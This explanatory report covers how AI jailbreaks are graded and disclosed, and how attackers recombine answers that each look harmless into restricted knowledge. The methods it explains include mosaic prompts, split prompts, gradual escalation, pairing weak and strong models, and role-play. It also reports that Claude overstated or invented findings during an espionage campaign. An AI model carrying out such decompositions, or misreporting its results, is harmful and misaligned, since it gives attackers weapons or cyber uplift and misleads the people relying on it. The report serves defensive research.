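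Looking for flaws appears in two of the groups, and which one applies depends on what other companies' models can do that month. This makes requests hard to classify, because when a user asks Fable 5 to check a large program, nobody knows yet whether its flaws are easy or hard to find.

Repairing code raises a similar problem. Anthropic counts fixing a known flaw as benign, but a model that repairs a flaw nobody has pointed out must first find it. Amazon's researchers got their results by asking for repairs, which is why Moussouris argues that any fix that stopped the technique would make the model worse at defence. Anthropic regarded the results as routine defensive work that its safety margin would normally have blocked. By that account, the safeguards failed only on requests that Anthropic hadn't thought very dangerous.

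### Anthropic's severity scale

Anthropic also published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale's five levels are CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak's level depends on its scores on four criteria.

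Capability gain is how much the jailbreak adds to the tools and information that attackers already have. The top score of 4 requires expert-level output, or a significant speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if misused. A jailbreak scores lower if only some of its output works and the attacker needs expertise to tell which. If the gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0, however easy or well known it is.

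Breadth is the range of targets and kinds of attack on which the same technique works. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.

Ease of weaponization measures how easily someone can turn a known technique into a working attack. A technique scores high if it succeeds on the first or second try, and low if it takes skilled prompting and many retries. This skill is in using language models, so a jailbreak that is hard to use can still help a hacker a great deal.

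Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. Public techniques get the highest score. A technique scores 0 if finding it takes months of specialist work, or if a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential.

The sum of the four scores gives a provisional level, which graders may raise but not lower. They might raise it if a narrow jailbreak uncovers a critical, hard-to-find flaw in widely used software, or if the developer has no quick way to fix the weakness. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to devastate a power grid, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirms the severity.

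Anthropic's examples include Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell just before then would have been severe, because no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak today would get CJS-0, because every scanner detects the flaw.

Amazon's jailbreak would also get CJS-0 if Anthropic's comparison with other models is right, even though Moussouris found the technique easy, as Fortune (2026) reports. Anthropic drafted the scale after the dispute, so the scale unsurprisingly supports its side. The principle is still reasonable, and it would have given the two sides a factual question to settle, which is whether other models could do the same thing. CNAS proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency routinely answer that question by reproducing each reported jailbreak and trying it on models across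 the industry. CNAS would also rate a jailbreak's depth, meaning whether it works for one exchange, a whole conversation or a long task by an agent. Anthropic has no separate criterion for depth.

A drawback of adding the scores is that an easy, well-known technique that gives attackers only slightly more capability than they had could get the same total as a secret one that gives them much more.

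### Two harmless cases

Suppose a bakery's chatbot is told not to reveal the shop's rye bread recipe, and a customer finds a prompt that makes it do so. The prompt works every time, and half the town knows it. But the bakery also prints the recipe on its flour bags, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0 regardless of the other three criteria.

Suppose a company runs prize quizzes, and its chatbot holds the answers to all future rounds. Somebody posts a prompt online that gets any answer on the first try. Nobody outside the company could get these answers any other way, and they would help even a champion. If a ruined quiz counts as a severe consequence, the jailbreak gets the highest score on all four criteria and is rated CJS-4.

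If the wording had worked for only one question and its finder had told only the company, it would have scored 0 for both breadth and discoverability. Its severity level would be lower, even though the one leaked answer would be just as good. If that answer decided the grand prize, a grader could use their discretion to raise the level.

### The Frontier Model Forum's version

In November 2026 Kumari, in *Explained*, an article for Business Standard, described version 1.0 of a framework from the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Like Anthropic's draft, it covers only jailbreaks of cyber safeguards. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* calls the two strikingly similar, though it has no confirmation that Anthropic helped to write the Forum's version. The four criteria are nearly the same, but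 each now runs from 0 to 3:

| Criterion | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No improvement on existing models or tools | Abilities similar to those of a model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | One action or target, with no way to adapt the technique | At least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack, without redesign |
| Ease of deployment | A highly knowledgeable person must steer the model | A novice can automate an attack with little effort |
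| Ease of discovery | Finding it takes a lot of money, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The Forum groups these scores into severity and likelihood, then combines them into a rating from low to critical. Capability gain now acts as both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores. This should keep a trivial jailbreak from rating highly just because it is widely known, which could happen when scores are simply added, as in Anthropic's method. The quiz jailbreak would probably score lower on scope, because giving away quiz answers is only one kind of task.

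The definition of the top score for capability gain has also changed. Anthropic's draft compares the output with what experts can do, while the Forum compares it with what the same model can do without safeguards. A jailbreak that removes all safeguards from a mediocre model seems to fit both a 3 and a 0, because the attacker gets everything the model can do, but all of it is available elsewhere. The Forum is taking comments until December 21 and advises against relying on the framework in the meantime. It also stresses that a jailbreak scored zero can still be harmful, and that such a jailbreak falls under ordinary policies and security ratings.

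Both frameworks measure how much a jailbreak adds to what is already available elsewhere. A poorly defended model, such as Grok 4.5, the cheapest to break in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, can therefore lower the ratings of jailbreaks on better-defended models. Several developers could each rate their own jailbreaks as minor because the other developers' models can be jailbroken too.

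### Reporting a jailbreak

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind told WIRED that FAR.AI's results weren't a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety, because jailbreaks differ in severity. They do differ, but outsiders can seldom check how severe a particular jailbreak was. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that developers grade the jailbreaks reported to them, often by unpublished criteria, and have an incentive to understate their severity because they like to advertise how well their models resist attack.

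Anthropic has very different rules for reporting and disclosing cyber and CBRN jailbreaks. Anyone can report a cyber jailbreak of Fable 5 without signing a non-disclosure agreement. They may tell other affected companies and may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, but Anthropic doesn't pay them. For CBRN jailbreaks, Anthropic runs a bounty programme that researchers must apply to join. They sign an agreement not to disclose any jailbreak without consent, even after Anthropic has fixed it. OpenAI's programme for CBRN jailbreaks has similar terms.

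Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains the difference better than the severity of the risk does, because Anthropic opened the cyber channel just after the Fable 5 suspension. The timing does suggest this, but secrecy is also easier to justify in biology. The details of a software flaw lose most of their value to an attacker once a company has patched it, whereas a method for making a pathogen stays dangerous. That is a reason to keep the model's answers secret, but it doesn't justify forbidding a researcher to warn a government or another developer that the same jailbreak works on its model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep prompts and harmful answers confidential, permit such warnings, and let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix.

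Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

Google's stated reason for its policy is that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines, so it relies on the feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons and found nowhere to describe the method that produced a harmful answer. They also argue that a few examples can be enough to block a whole class of jailbreaks. After Amazon's report, Anthropic had a new classifier working in about two weeks, which partly supports their argument. However, the extra false refusals suggest that a quick fix can be crude.

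For the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to receive jailbreaks, grade them and notify every affected company. The CERT Coordination Center has done similar work for software flaws since 1988. The US government is setting up a clearinghouse for cybersecurity vulnerabilities under an executive order of June 2, and Axios expects it to handle jailbreak reports too.

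### Permitted answers that add up

These channels and scales are all for jailbreaks. A researcher who found that a dozen permitted answers together provide something restricted might struggle to get the finding rated, because no safeguard failed. If a grader assessed the answers one at a time, each would probably score zero for capability gain, which ends the scoring on Anthropic's scale. Anthropic lets graders raise a jailbreak's level when it combines with other open findings to create a materially worse risk, but this rule covers combinations of reported jailbreaks, not of permitted answers.

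A grader could instead treat the whole set of questions as one technique and rate the combined answers. Kumari's list of jailbreak methods includes breaking a request into smaller steps, so some people would already count this as a jailbreak. The rating would then depend largely on how hard the answers are to combine. By Anthropic's reasoning, a set that only an expert could combine should score lower than one that a novice could use. Amazon's finding was close to such a case, because the model made ordinary repairs and the researchers did much of the rest by hand.

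Kumari also reports Microsoft's advice to judge an incident by its consequences rather than by the jailbreak technique. By that standard, recombining harmless queries would be as severe as a jailbreak with the same consequences. Somebody would still have to notice those consequences, though, and a stateless safeguard can't connect the answers to separate queries.

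## Recombination of permitted answers into restricted knowledge

Suppose a company's payroll database reports average salaries for groups of staff but never gives one person's pay. Somebody asks for the average salary of all ten employees and gets 52,000. The next day they ask for the average of the nine employees other than the director and get 48,000. The director's salary is now a matter of arithmetic:

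10 × 52,000 − 9 × 48,000 = 520,000 − 432,000 = 88,000

Both answers complied with the rule because one covered a group of ten people and the other a group of nine. Nobody jailbroke the database, and it never output the number 88,000.

Recombination means collecting answers that a service permits one by one and joining them into knowledge that it restricts. The user divides a goal into smaller questions and asks them separately. For example, someone who wants to know one person's salary can ask for two totals that differ only by that salary, then subtract one from the other. Researchers who study language models usually call this a decomposition attack or mosaic prompting. It is hard to stop because the user combines the answers outside the service, where no filter can block them.

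### Averages that give people away

Database researchers were already working on this problem in the 1970s. Dobkin, Jones and Lipton set the standard that no sequence of queries to a census database should let someone deduce exact information about any individual in it. The payroll rule does not meet this standard because it tests one query at a time.

Refusing questions about small groups wouldn't have protected the director, because the groups had nine and ten members. The database would also have to refuse questions about groups that leave out only a few people. Denning, Denning and Schwartz showed in *The Tracker* (1979) that even the two limits together usually fail. Their example is a college database of twelve people that refuses any question covering fewer than two or more than ten of them. Dodd is the only female professor of computer science. A snooper asks for the total salary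 of all the women, which is $90,000, and then of the women who aren't computer science professors, which is $75,000. The database answers both questions because the groups have five and four members, and the difference of $15,000 is Dodd's salary.

For this method the snooper has to find a suitable pair of groups for each victim. Denning and colleagues also found a method that reuses one group, which they call a general tracker, for everybody. If C is the person or group that the database won't discuss, T is the tracker and q is the total salary of whoever a question covers, then

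q(C) = q(C or T) + q(C or not T) − q(everyone).

The first two terms on the right count C twice and everyone else once, so subtracting the grand total leaves C alone. The database doesn't return the grand total directly, but the snooper can get it by adding q(T) and q(not T). If T is the men, the sum for Dodd is 119,000 + 90,000 − 194,000 = 15,000. Almost every database has a general tracker, which is usually easy to find. Limits strict enough to interfere with trackers make the database useless for statistics and still don't secure the records.

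By 1983, researchers called this the inference problem. That year, Denning and Schlorer's *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases* surveyed the possible defences. It separates memoryless controls, which keep no record of earlier queries, from audit-based controls, which check each new answer against those already released. These correspond to the stateless and stateful safeguards of today's AI services. A database owner can also decide in advance on a fixed set of statistics that are safe to release together, but a chatbot's developer can't easily do the same because the chatbot writes a new answer to each question.

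Users can also supply part of the restricted knowledge themselves. *Understanding Database Reconstruction Attacks on Public Data* (Garfinkel, Abowd and Martindale, 2019) gives the example of a city block with two residents whose average age is 35. A stranger learns little about either resident from the average, but a resident who is 25 can work out that the other is 45. A publisher therefore can't tell how much a statistic reveals without knowing what readers already know.

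### Secrets made of unclassified facts

Governments have the same difficulty with military and scientific secrets. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which sets rules for classifying US national security information, lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals an association or relationship that the individual items don't, and if that connection meets the usual standards for classification.

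Classification experts have long disagreed about whether a compilation of unclassified items should be classified. Quist (1991), a classification officer at Oak Ridge, a US nuclear research site, argued in *Classification of Compilations of Information* that a compilation should stay unclassified if all its parts are unclassified and the compiler has added nothing of substance. He was writing under an earlier classification order. He reasoned that an adversary who can get all the parts can also put them together, so classifying the government's own copy protects very little. He also argued that releasing an unclassified item does no damage by definition, so releasing many of them does none either.

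In the payroll example, neither average reveals the director's salary, but the two together do, so adding up the damage from releasing each alone understates the damage from releasing both. Quist would answer that treating both averages as harmless was a mistake. He relies on what people who classify information call the keystone principle, which holds that if someone cuts a secret picture into jigsaw pieces, at least one piece must stay secret. The US Atomic Energy Commission applied this principle to production and shipping records in 1959. One record might reveal only a trivial quantity of material, but enough records would reveal the programme's total, so the commission wanted enough of them classified that nobody could work out the total from the rest.

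An AI developer could follow the keystone principle by restricting at least one piece of every dangerous whole. This is easier for a government classifier, who already knows the secret and has to divide it safely. The developer would have to choose pieces to restrict for every restricted question, including questions whose answers it doesn't know, and for every way of dividing them. Ordinary users will also want many of the pieces it withholds. For example, the immunology student's question about antibodies is a good candidate for a keystone, but it would also be a good question for an exam.

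The executive order controls what officials may do with the compiled document, but it can't prevent an outsider from compiling public facts. Similarly, an AI service can refuse to write the combined answer, but the user can still combine the permitted answers without it.

### Mosaic prompts

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, brought the problem to language models under the name "mosaic prompts". They describe a forbidden text w as

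w = S(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ),

where each e is a permitted answer and S is the structure, meaning the knowledge of how the answers fit together. For the payroll, e₁ is 52,000, e₂ is 48,000, and S is the instruction to multiply each by the size of its group and subtract.

Glukhov and colleagues describe a filter as a rule that passes a text if it belongs to a set P of permitted texts and otherwise replaces it with something harmless, such as a refusal. In a mosaic attack, every piece e belongs to P. If the user asks for each piece in a separate conversation, the filter can't access the other pieces or S. A more accurate filter wouldn't help, because the existing one has classified every piece correctly. The paper's examples are malicious programs made of functions that ordinary software also needs. Glukhov and colleagues credit Isaac Asimov with a very similar idea. In his fiction, robots that may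 not harm humans each carry out an innocent-looking task, and the tasks together poison somebody.

The researchers who describe this attack acknowledge a serious limitation. Recombination is a threat only when the pieces contain something the user didn't know and the user knows enough to ask for the right pieces and fit them together. A chatbot will type any letter on request, for example, so a user could get any forbidden text one letter at a time, but only by already knowing the text. Many people who would like to misuse a model won't know enough to request and combine the right pieces, though the model may explain how the pieces fit together if they ask in an innocent way.

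Glukhov and colleagues consider a model that accepts only approved prompts and returns only approved answers. In principle, the provider could check in advance whether any combination of answers is dangerous, much as a statistics office can with a fixed set of tables, but there are too many combinations for this to be practical. With only 1,000 approved answers, there are more than 166 million ways to choose three. The model would also be little more than a large lookup table.

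The same paper has impossibility proofs about output filters, but mosaic prompts don't depend on them. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that providers should treat misuse as a computer security problem and manage it with tools such as access controls and user monitoring, rather than expect a better classifier to solve it.

### Forcing an output and inferring an answer

A later paper, *Breach by a Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2025), distinguishes two kinds of attacker by their goals. A forcing adversary (the paper's term is "security adversary") wants the model to produce a forbidden output. The attacker scores 1 if the output belongs to the forbidden set and 0 if it doesn't, and anyone can check by reading the output. People who use jailbreaks are forcing adversaries.

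An inferring, or "inferential", adversary wants to know the answer to a forbidden question and doesn't care whether the model ever states it. Success is a matter of degree. When a question has one correct answer, Glukhov, Han and colleagues measure the leak as

p₁ × log(p₁ / p₀),

where p₀ is the attacker's confidence in the correct answer before using the model and p₁ is their confidence afterwards. Suppose an attacker's confidence rises from 10% to 90%. With natural logarithms, the leak is 0.9 × log 9, or about 1.98. For an attacker who goes from 0.1% to 0.9%, confidence has also risen ninefold, but the leak is only about 0.02. The formula multiplies by p₁ to produce this difference, since someone who is less than 1% confident in the correct answer still knows almost nothing useful.

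A model can therefore resist every attempt to force a forbidden output and still leak a great deal of restricted knowledge. The size of the leak also depends on what the attacker already knows. An expert who knew the result learns nothing from a set of answers that would teach a great deal to someone who lacked only those facts. A provider can search its logs for forbidden outputs, but it can't calculate from the logs alone how much a user has learned.

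The measure also has a gap, because someone can be confident of a correct answer without being able to carry out a project. Somebody could learn every fact in a bread recipe and still bake a bad loaf. Biological weapons depend heavily on practical laboratory skill, so a large leak by this measure may amount to modest uplift.

Glukhov, Han and colleagues hope that AI safety will develop as privacy research did. Organisations that published personal data once thought removing people's names was enough, until researchers identified individuals by combining the data with other sources. One response was differential privacy, a mathematical framework that limits how much any one person's record can affect what a database reveals, usually by adding random noise to the answers.

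Noise works well for the payroll. If the database had reported averages of 52,300 and 47,600, each would have been less than 1% off, which hardly matters to anyone studying the company's pay. The snooper's subtraction would have given 94,600, which is 6,600 too high, because multiplying the averages by ten and nine also multiplies their errors. It is much less clear how to add noise to an explanation of how antibodies work. A student can't use an answer with random mistakes in it, and Glukhov, Han and colleagues accept that any effective defence against inference will make answers somewhat less useful to ordinary users.

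### Split prompts and gradual escalation

Two kinds of jailbreak resemble recombination because they also break a request into parts. For example, if the bakery chatbot must not reveal its rye bread recipe, a customer could split the forbidden request into fragments, put them all in one prompt and tell the chatbot to reassemble them and answer. The customer could also start by asking about the history of rye and move closer to the recipe with each message until the chatbot reveals it.

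Either way, the recipe ends up in the chatbot's output, so Glukhov, Han and colleagues class both methods as forcing. A filter that reads the output has a chance to block the recipe, and Anthropic's exchange classifier addresses this type of attack.

To recombine, the customer would ask on separate days which flours the shop buys, how long its doughs rest and how hot its ovens run, all of which the bakery is happy to discuss, and then work out the recipe at home. An inspector who read each conversation in full would find no recipe in any of them. It matters that the customer asks separately, because a classifier that reads whole conversations might notice the purpose of the questions if they all appeared in one.

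An attacker probably needs to be fairly skilled to combine permitted answers into restricted knowledge. In the 2023 mosaic attack, this step required human knowledge, which limited the number of people who could carry it out.

### A weaker model that does the joining

An attacker who lacks this knowledge may be able to get it from another AI model. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) observe in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that many malicious tasks combine a hard but harmless part with an easy but harmful one. A leading model can do the hard part, and its developer has no reason to block the request. For the easy part, the attacker can privately run a weaker model with few restrictions. At each step the attacker chooses a model and a prompt based on all the answers so far, and succeeds if any model produces the harmful result.

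Sometimes a person can see how to divide the task. In one experiment, the strong model wrote a secure program to an ordinary specification, and the weak model then edited a security flaw into it. For tasks with no obvious division, Jones and colleagues automated the process. The weak model generated three harmless tasks related to the harmful one, the strong model solved them, and the weak model used the solutions as examples when attempting the harmful task.

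The two salary averages are parts of the calculation that reveals the director's pay, but a worked example in the automated method may only show the weak model how to do something similar, without appearing in the finished product. A provider that searched its logs for parts of a dangerous product could therefore miss these answers even if it knew exactly what the product looked like.

To check that the results came from combining models and not just from dividing the task, Jones and colleagues also ran the divided tasks with a single model doing every step. The pairs did better in most of these tests. On the programming tasks, strong models working alone mostly failed because they refused, and weak models because they weren't capable enough. The researchers didn't try every jailbreak on the strong models, so a good jailbreak might have worked better than recombination on some tasks. But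 recombination would still work with a strong model that nobody could jailbreak, because it uses that model as its developer intended.

They also rule out the trivial case in which an attacker who can already produce the harmful result pastes it into a chatbot, asks for a copy and claims to have misused the model. Like the example of typing out single letters, this case shows that recombination is useful only to an attacker who is limited in some way. The attacker must have enough skill, or a good enough second model, to divide the task and join the answers, but be unable to do the whole task without help.

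As open models improve, they get better at combining answers from a restricted model, but attackers who have them also need those answers less. An attacker in 2026 can use a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which is far better at this than the models Jones and colleagues used. The uplift depends on the capability gap between the open and restricted models and on how well the weaker one can use the answers it receives.

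### Recorded cases

Researchers often say that recombination already happens outside the laboratory. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, call such attacks common in practice and give two examples, a bombing and a series of fraudulent job applications. Anthropic's account of a Chinese espionage campaign is a third possible case. For any of these to count as recombination, the service must have permitted each answer individually, the user must have obtained the answers separately, and the combination must be something the service would have refused to provide. Without the last condition, the definition would include any crime for which someone looked up several pieces of ordinary information.

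On January 1, 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army soldier, shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck loaded with fireworks and fuel outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. The truck exploded, causing minor injuries to seven people. He had used ChatGPT to plan the bombing. According to the Associated Press article *Man who exploded Cybertruck outside Trump hotel in Las Vegas* (Catalini, 2025), he was looking for information on explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. Brown and colleagues quote the same list and contrast it with asking directly how to build a bomb.

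The list leaves out the most incriminating questions. According to an entry in the AI Incident Database, slides the police released showed that he also asked about explosives, how to detonate them, and where to buy materials along his route. TechSpot reports that he asked more than 17 questions about firearms and explosions within an hour, in plain English and with no wording that might evade ChatGPT's safeguards. The sheriff wasn't aware of anything that would have flagged the questions.

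Livelsberger's questions went unflagged, even though he didn't disguise his subject and a stateless classifier could have flagged several of them individually. It is unclear how much the answers helped him. OpenAI said that ChatGPT gave him information already available on the internet, along with warnings, while the sheriff called the use of AI a "game-changer". Nearly a week after the explosion, investigators still weren't certain what had set it off.

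The job applications are a much better example. Brown and colleagues take this case from a 2025 threat report by OpenAI, in which people used language models at each step of the recruitment process to get remote jobs under false identities. The models drafted cover letters and answered interview questions, as they do for honest applicants, and the fraudsters used the results elsewhere. No single request gave the model a reason to refuse. The provider had to compare the activity of many users to find the fraud.

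Even so, the case provides little evidence about safeguards for particular subjects. The fraudsters assembled a deception, and no developer restricts knowledge of how to apply for a job. They may have made separate requests because employers ask for a cover letter and an interview separately, rather than to avoid detection. The case shows that permitted answers can add up to serious misuse, but not that anyone has assembled restricted biology or weapons knowledge this way.

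The espionage campaign used both recombination and jailbreaking. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. The group built a framework that divided each attack into small technical tasks, gave them to separate Claude agents and collected the results across many sessions. Each task looked legitimate on its own, and the agents had no access to the wider malicious context.

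That matches the definition closely, but dividing the tasks wasn't enough to get past Claude's training. The operators also pretended to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and told Claude it was helping with defensive tests. Anthropic's report calls this role-play the key to getting Claude to take part, and its shorter public summary describes the method as jailbreaking. Some of the tasks, such as testing stolen passwords on a company's systems, are acceptable only with the company's consent. The false story made these tasks look permissible, and dividing the work kept each agent from learning enough to doubt it.

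Some of the joining also took place inside the service, because Claude helped to coordinate the agents. By Anthropic's estimate, it carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while human operators approved the important steps. The group mostly used Claude to take actions, such as searching databases and copying files, whereas a recombiner in the strict sense collects knowledge. The operators also had to check Claude's results, because it often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting login details that didn't work. Anyone who recombines a model's answers has this problem, and it is probably worse for people who know too little about the subject to spot a false answer.

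None of these cases clearly shows someone assembling harmless answers into restricted scientific knowledge. The conventional weapons cases in Anthropic's 2026 misuse report may come closer, because the people involved split their work across sessions to hide its purpose, but their individual requests may not all have been harmless. Brown and colleagues' two examples therefore don't support their description of recombination as common.

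However, the lack of a clear case isn't good evidence that recombination is rare. Livelsberger's questions became public because a truck exploded, the job fraud involved many users, and the espionage campaign sent several requests a second at its peak. Someone who asked a few ordinary questions a week would produce none of these signs, and a provider that judged each request alone would have no reason to investigate.

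## How much recombined answers help an attacker

Developers usually test safeguards by counting how many attacks produce a forbidden answer. An attack that combines only permitted answers scores zero on this test. To detect recombination, a tester has to compare what the attacker can answer or do after the attack with what they could answer or do before it.

### Two measures of what an attacker gains

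One measure is the leakage formula from *Breach by a Thousand Leaks*, which Glukhov and colleagues call impermissible information leakage. It multiplies the attacker's final confidence in the correct answer by the logarithm of how many times that confidence has grown. Someone who knows nothing about a multiple-choice question with four options should give the correct one a probability of 0.25. If a few permitted answers raise that to 0.80, the leakage is

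0.80 × ln(0.80 / 0.25) ≈ 0.80 × 1.163 ≈ 0.93 nats.

A nat is the unit of information used with natural logarithms. Complete certainty would have given ln 4, or about 1.39 nats, so this attacker has gained about two thirds of the maximum.

Leakage is easy to calculate when the attacker is a language model, since researchers can read off the probability it gives to each option. People are much worse at reporting such numbers. A simpler measure, which Brown and colleagues use, puts a number on uplift:

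uplift = success rate with the protected model − success rate without it

An attacker who can answer 30 of 100 questions alone and 50 with the protected model's help has an uplift of 20 percentage points.

### The first experiments

Glukhov and colleagues tested recombination on questions from WMDP, a public multiple-choice set used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They kept 744 questions that at least one of two safety filters flagged. A small open model acted as the attacker and could send at most six questions to a much larger model protected by several filters. Recombination leaked more information than PAIR, an automated jailbreak method, and triggered the filters less often. It also worked on a model that had undergone unlearning.

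The small model often failed because it left out context that the larger model needed. Other questions could not be split into useful parts because the answer was a single fact that nobody could work out from other facts. The attacker's "sub-question" was then just the original question, which a filter can block.

WMDP was a poor choice for measuring uplift, though. When Brown and colleagues put WMDP questions to two versions of Claude, the models refused fewer than 0.1% of them. The filters in the earlier experiment were stricter than the developer's own refusal training, so a real attacker could often have asked the questions directly.

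### Fifty questions that are hard, refused and answerable

Brown and colleagues therefore built their own question set, Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses (BSD). A useful question has to be too hard for the attacker's weak model, because otherwise the attacker needs no help. A well-guarded model has to refuse it, because otherwise there is no safeguard to get around. Some strong model also has to be able to answer it, because otherwise a failed attack is no evidence that the safeguard worked.

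They had GPT-4.1 rewrite WMDP questions into more harmful ones, which produced 4,800 candidates in biology. Three strong models that were willing to answer then attempted each candidate, and the 4,042 on which all three agreed went forward. Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet refused 1,227 of these. Finally, Brown and colleagues kept only questions that two weaker open models got wrong in at least four of five runs. Fifty biology questions remained, about 1% of the candidates. (An appendix describes three rounds with 7,500 candidates in total, which would make the share smaller still.)

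The last filter kept only questions that weak models got wrong often enough, and it removed 96% of the questions that Claude had refused. If the weak models had been guessing among four options, it would have removed only about 37%. So the weak models evidently knew something about most of the questions Claude refused, and refusing them protected very little.

The fifty remaining questions appear to be hard because they require ability in biology. Across ten models, scores on BSD had a correlation of 0.94 with general ability on biology tests, compared with 0.11 for the original WMDP biology questions.

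Brown and colleagues then attacked seven strong models, with at most twelve calls to the strong model for each question. For recombination, a small open model called Qwen2.5-7B divided up the question and combined the answers. In an improved version, they first trained it to ask better sub-questions. The percentages are correct answers:

| Strong model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak tested | Recombination | Improved recombination |
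|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 45.3% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 41.6% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 52.8% | 65.6% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 52.0% | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 70.7% | 68.4% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 79.3% | 82.0% |
| o3-mini | 77.7% | 86.1% | 82.0% | 81.2% |

With GPT-5, recombination did far better than any jailbreak. With Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini, which answered most of the questions when asked directly, it did worse than the best jailbreak. Brown and colleagues conclude that recombination is most effective against the safest models. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused almost as consistently as GPT-5, and a jailbreak worked just as well on it as recombination did. A better interpretation may be that recombination helps attackers where jailbreaks fail, which would make it more attractive as developers get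 better at stopping jailbreaks.

GPT-5 answered 48.3% of the sub-questions and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 42.0%, so a safeguard that judges each request alone still blocked more than half of them. A more skilful attacker might word the questions less suspiciously. Attackers can also combine the two routes by jailbreaking the sub-questions that the model refuses. On an easier set of 126 questions, with a much smaller target model, this raised the success rate from 84% to 87%.

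### How much of the gain is real

Recombination raised GPT-5's score from 1.3% to 50.6%. This rise shows how much recombination undid the model's refusals, but it greatly overstates what the attacker gained, because a refusal scores zero while random guessing scores 25% on average.

The same problem affects the comparison with jailbreaks. Suppose that every time the best jailbreak failed on GPT-5, the model had refused, and the attacker then guessed. The jailbreak's score would rise to

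18.7 + 0.25 × 81.3 ≈ 39.0%.

Recombination therefore outperforms the best jailbreak by 12 to 32 points, depending on how many of the failures were refusals.

The right baseline for uplift is the weak model working without help. Brown and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B divide the questions, answer the parts and combine the answers on its own. It scored between 27.6% and 33.2%, depending on the number of parts, only slightly better than guessing. Subtracting this from the 50.6% scored with help leaves an uplift of roughly 20 points, or about ten of the fifty questions.

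This control also indicates that the gain came from knowledge in the strong model's answers. Dividing a question into parts barely helped when the weak model had to answer the parts itself, and training it to ask better sub-questions helped only when a strong model answered them. On ordinary WMDP questions, which the strong model was willing to answer, dividing the question produced worse results than asking directly.

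The uplift shrinks when the attacker has a better open model. Qwen2.5-72B scored 68% on the questions alone and 78% with help from GPT-5. Qwen3-235B, a larger and newer open model, scored 73% either way. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is less heavily guarded than GPT-5, raised Qwen3-235B's score by 12 points. Llama 3.1 405B gained 37 points from GPT-5, but scored only 34% alone, partly because it refused some of the questions. An attacker could remove much of that refusal with a little fine-tuning, so some of this gain was available without GPT-5.

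So GPT-5's answers to these questions gave no measurable help to someone who already had Qwen3-235B in 2025. Open models have improved since, so measuring uplift from today's restricted models would require harder questions that the best open models can't answer. Brown and colleagues also point out that a protected service can help in ways that accuracy doesn't measure. For example, an attacker who can run a model only slowly at home can get far more done in a day on the provider's hardware.

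### What fifty multiple-choice questions can't settle

Brown and colleagues give a margin of about two points on most scores, but this seems to reflect variation between repeated runs on the same fifty questions. If the fifty are a sample of all the questions an attacker might have, the sampling error on a score of 50% gives a range of about 36% to 64%. Sampling error probably doesn't explain the difference between 50.6% and a baseline near 30%, but it could explain a gap of three or four points between two methods.

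The multiple-choice format also makes recombination easier than it would be in practice. The model that divided the questions could see all four options and use them to decide what to ask. Somebody with a real project has no such list and must think of the possibilities before asking about them.

The answer key came from three strong models, not human experts. A question counted as answerable if all three chose the same option, but models trained on similar text can share a mistake. One of the three was a Qwen3 model, yet Qwen3-235B agreed with the finished key only 73% of the time. This suggests that some of the answers are unstable, although the two models may have been different versions of Qwen3.

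The questions are also synthetic, and Brown and colleagues used Claude's refusals to decide which ones were harmful. Other developers' models evidently refuse fewer of them, since o3-mini answered more than three quarters correctly without any attack. In a smaller set of 15 cybersecurity questions, recombination gave less uplift, partly because the models refused fewer of those questions to begin with.

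Despite these caveats, a weak model did get restricted answers out of GPT-5 that jailbreaks mostly failed to get, and the control rules out the obvious alternative explanations. The size of the effect is much less certain.

### Splitting up tasks for agents

Completing a harmful project takes much more than answering a quiz question correctly. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested whether AI agents, which can use software tools, would carry out a whole harmful task if they received it in pieces. Its benchmark, DecompBench, has 253 tasks in a simulated company with working databases, file storage and messaging. Nearly half involve financial crime or tampering with audit records.

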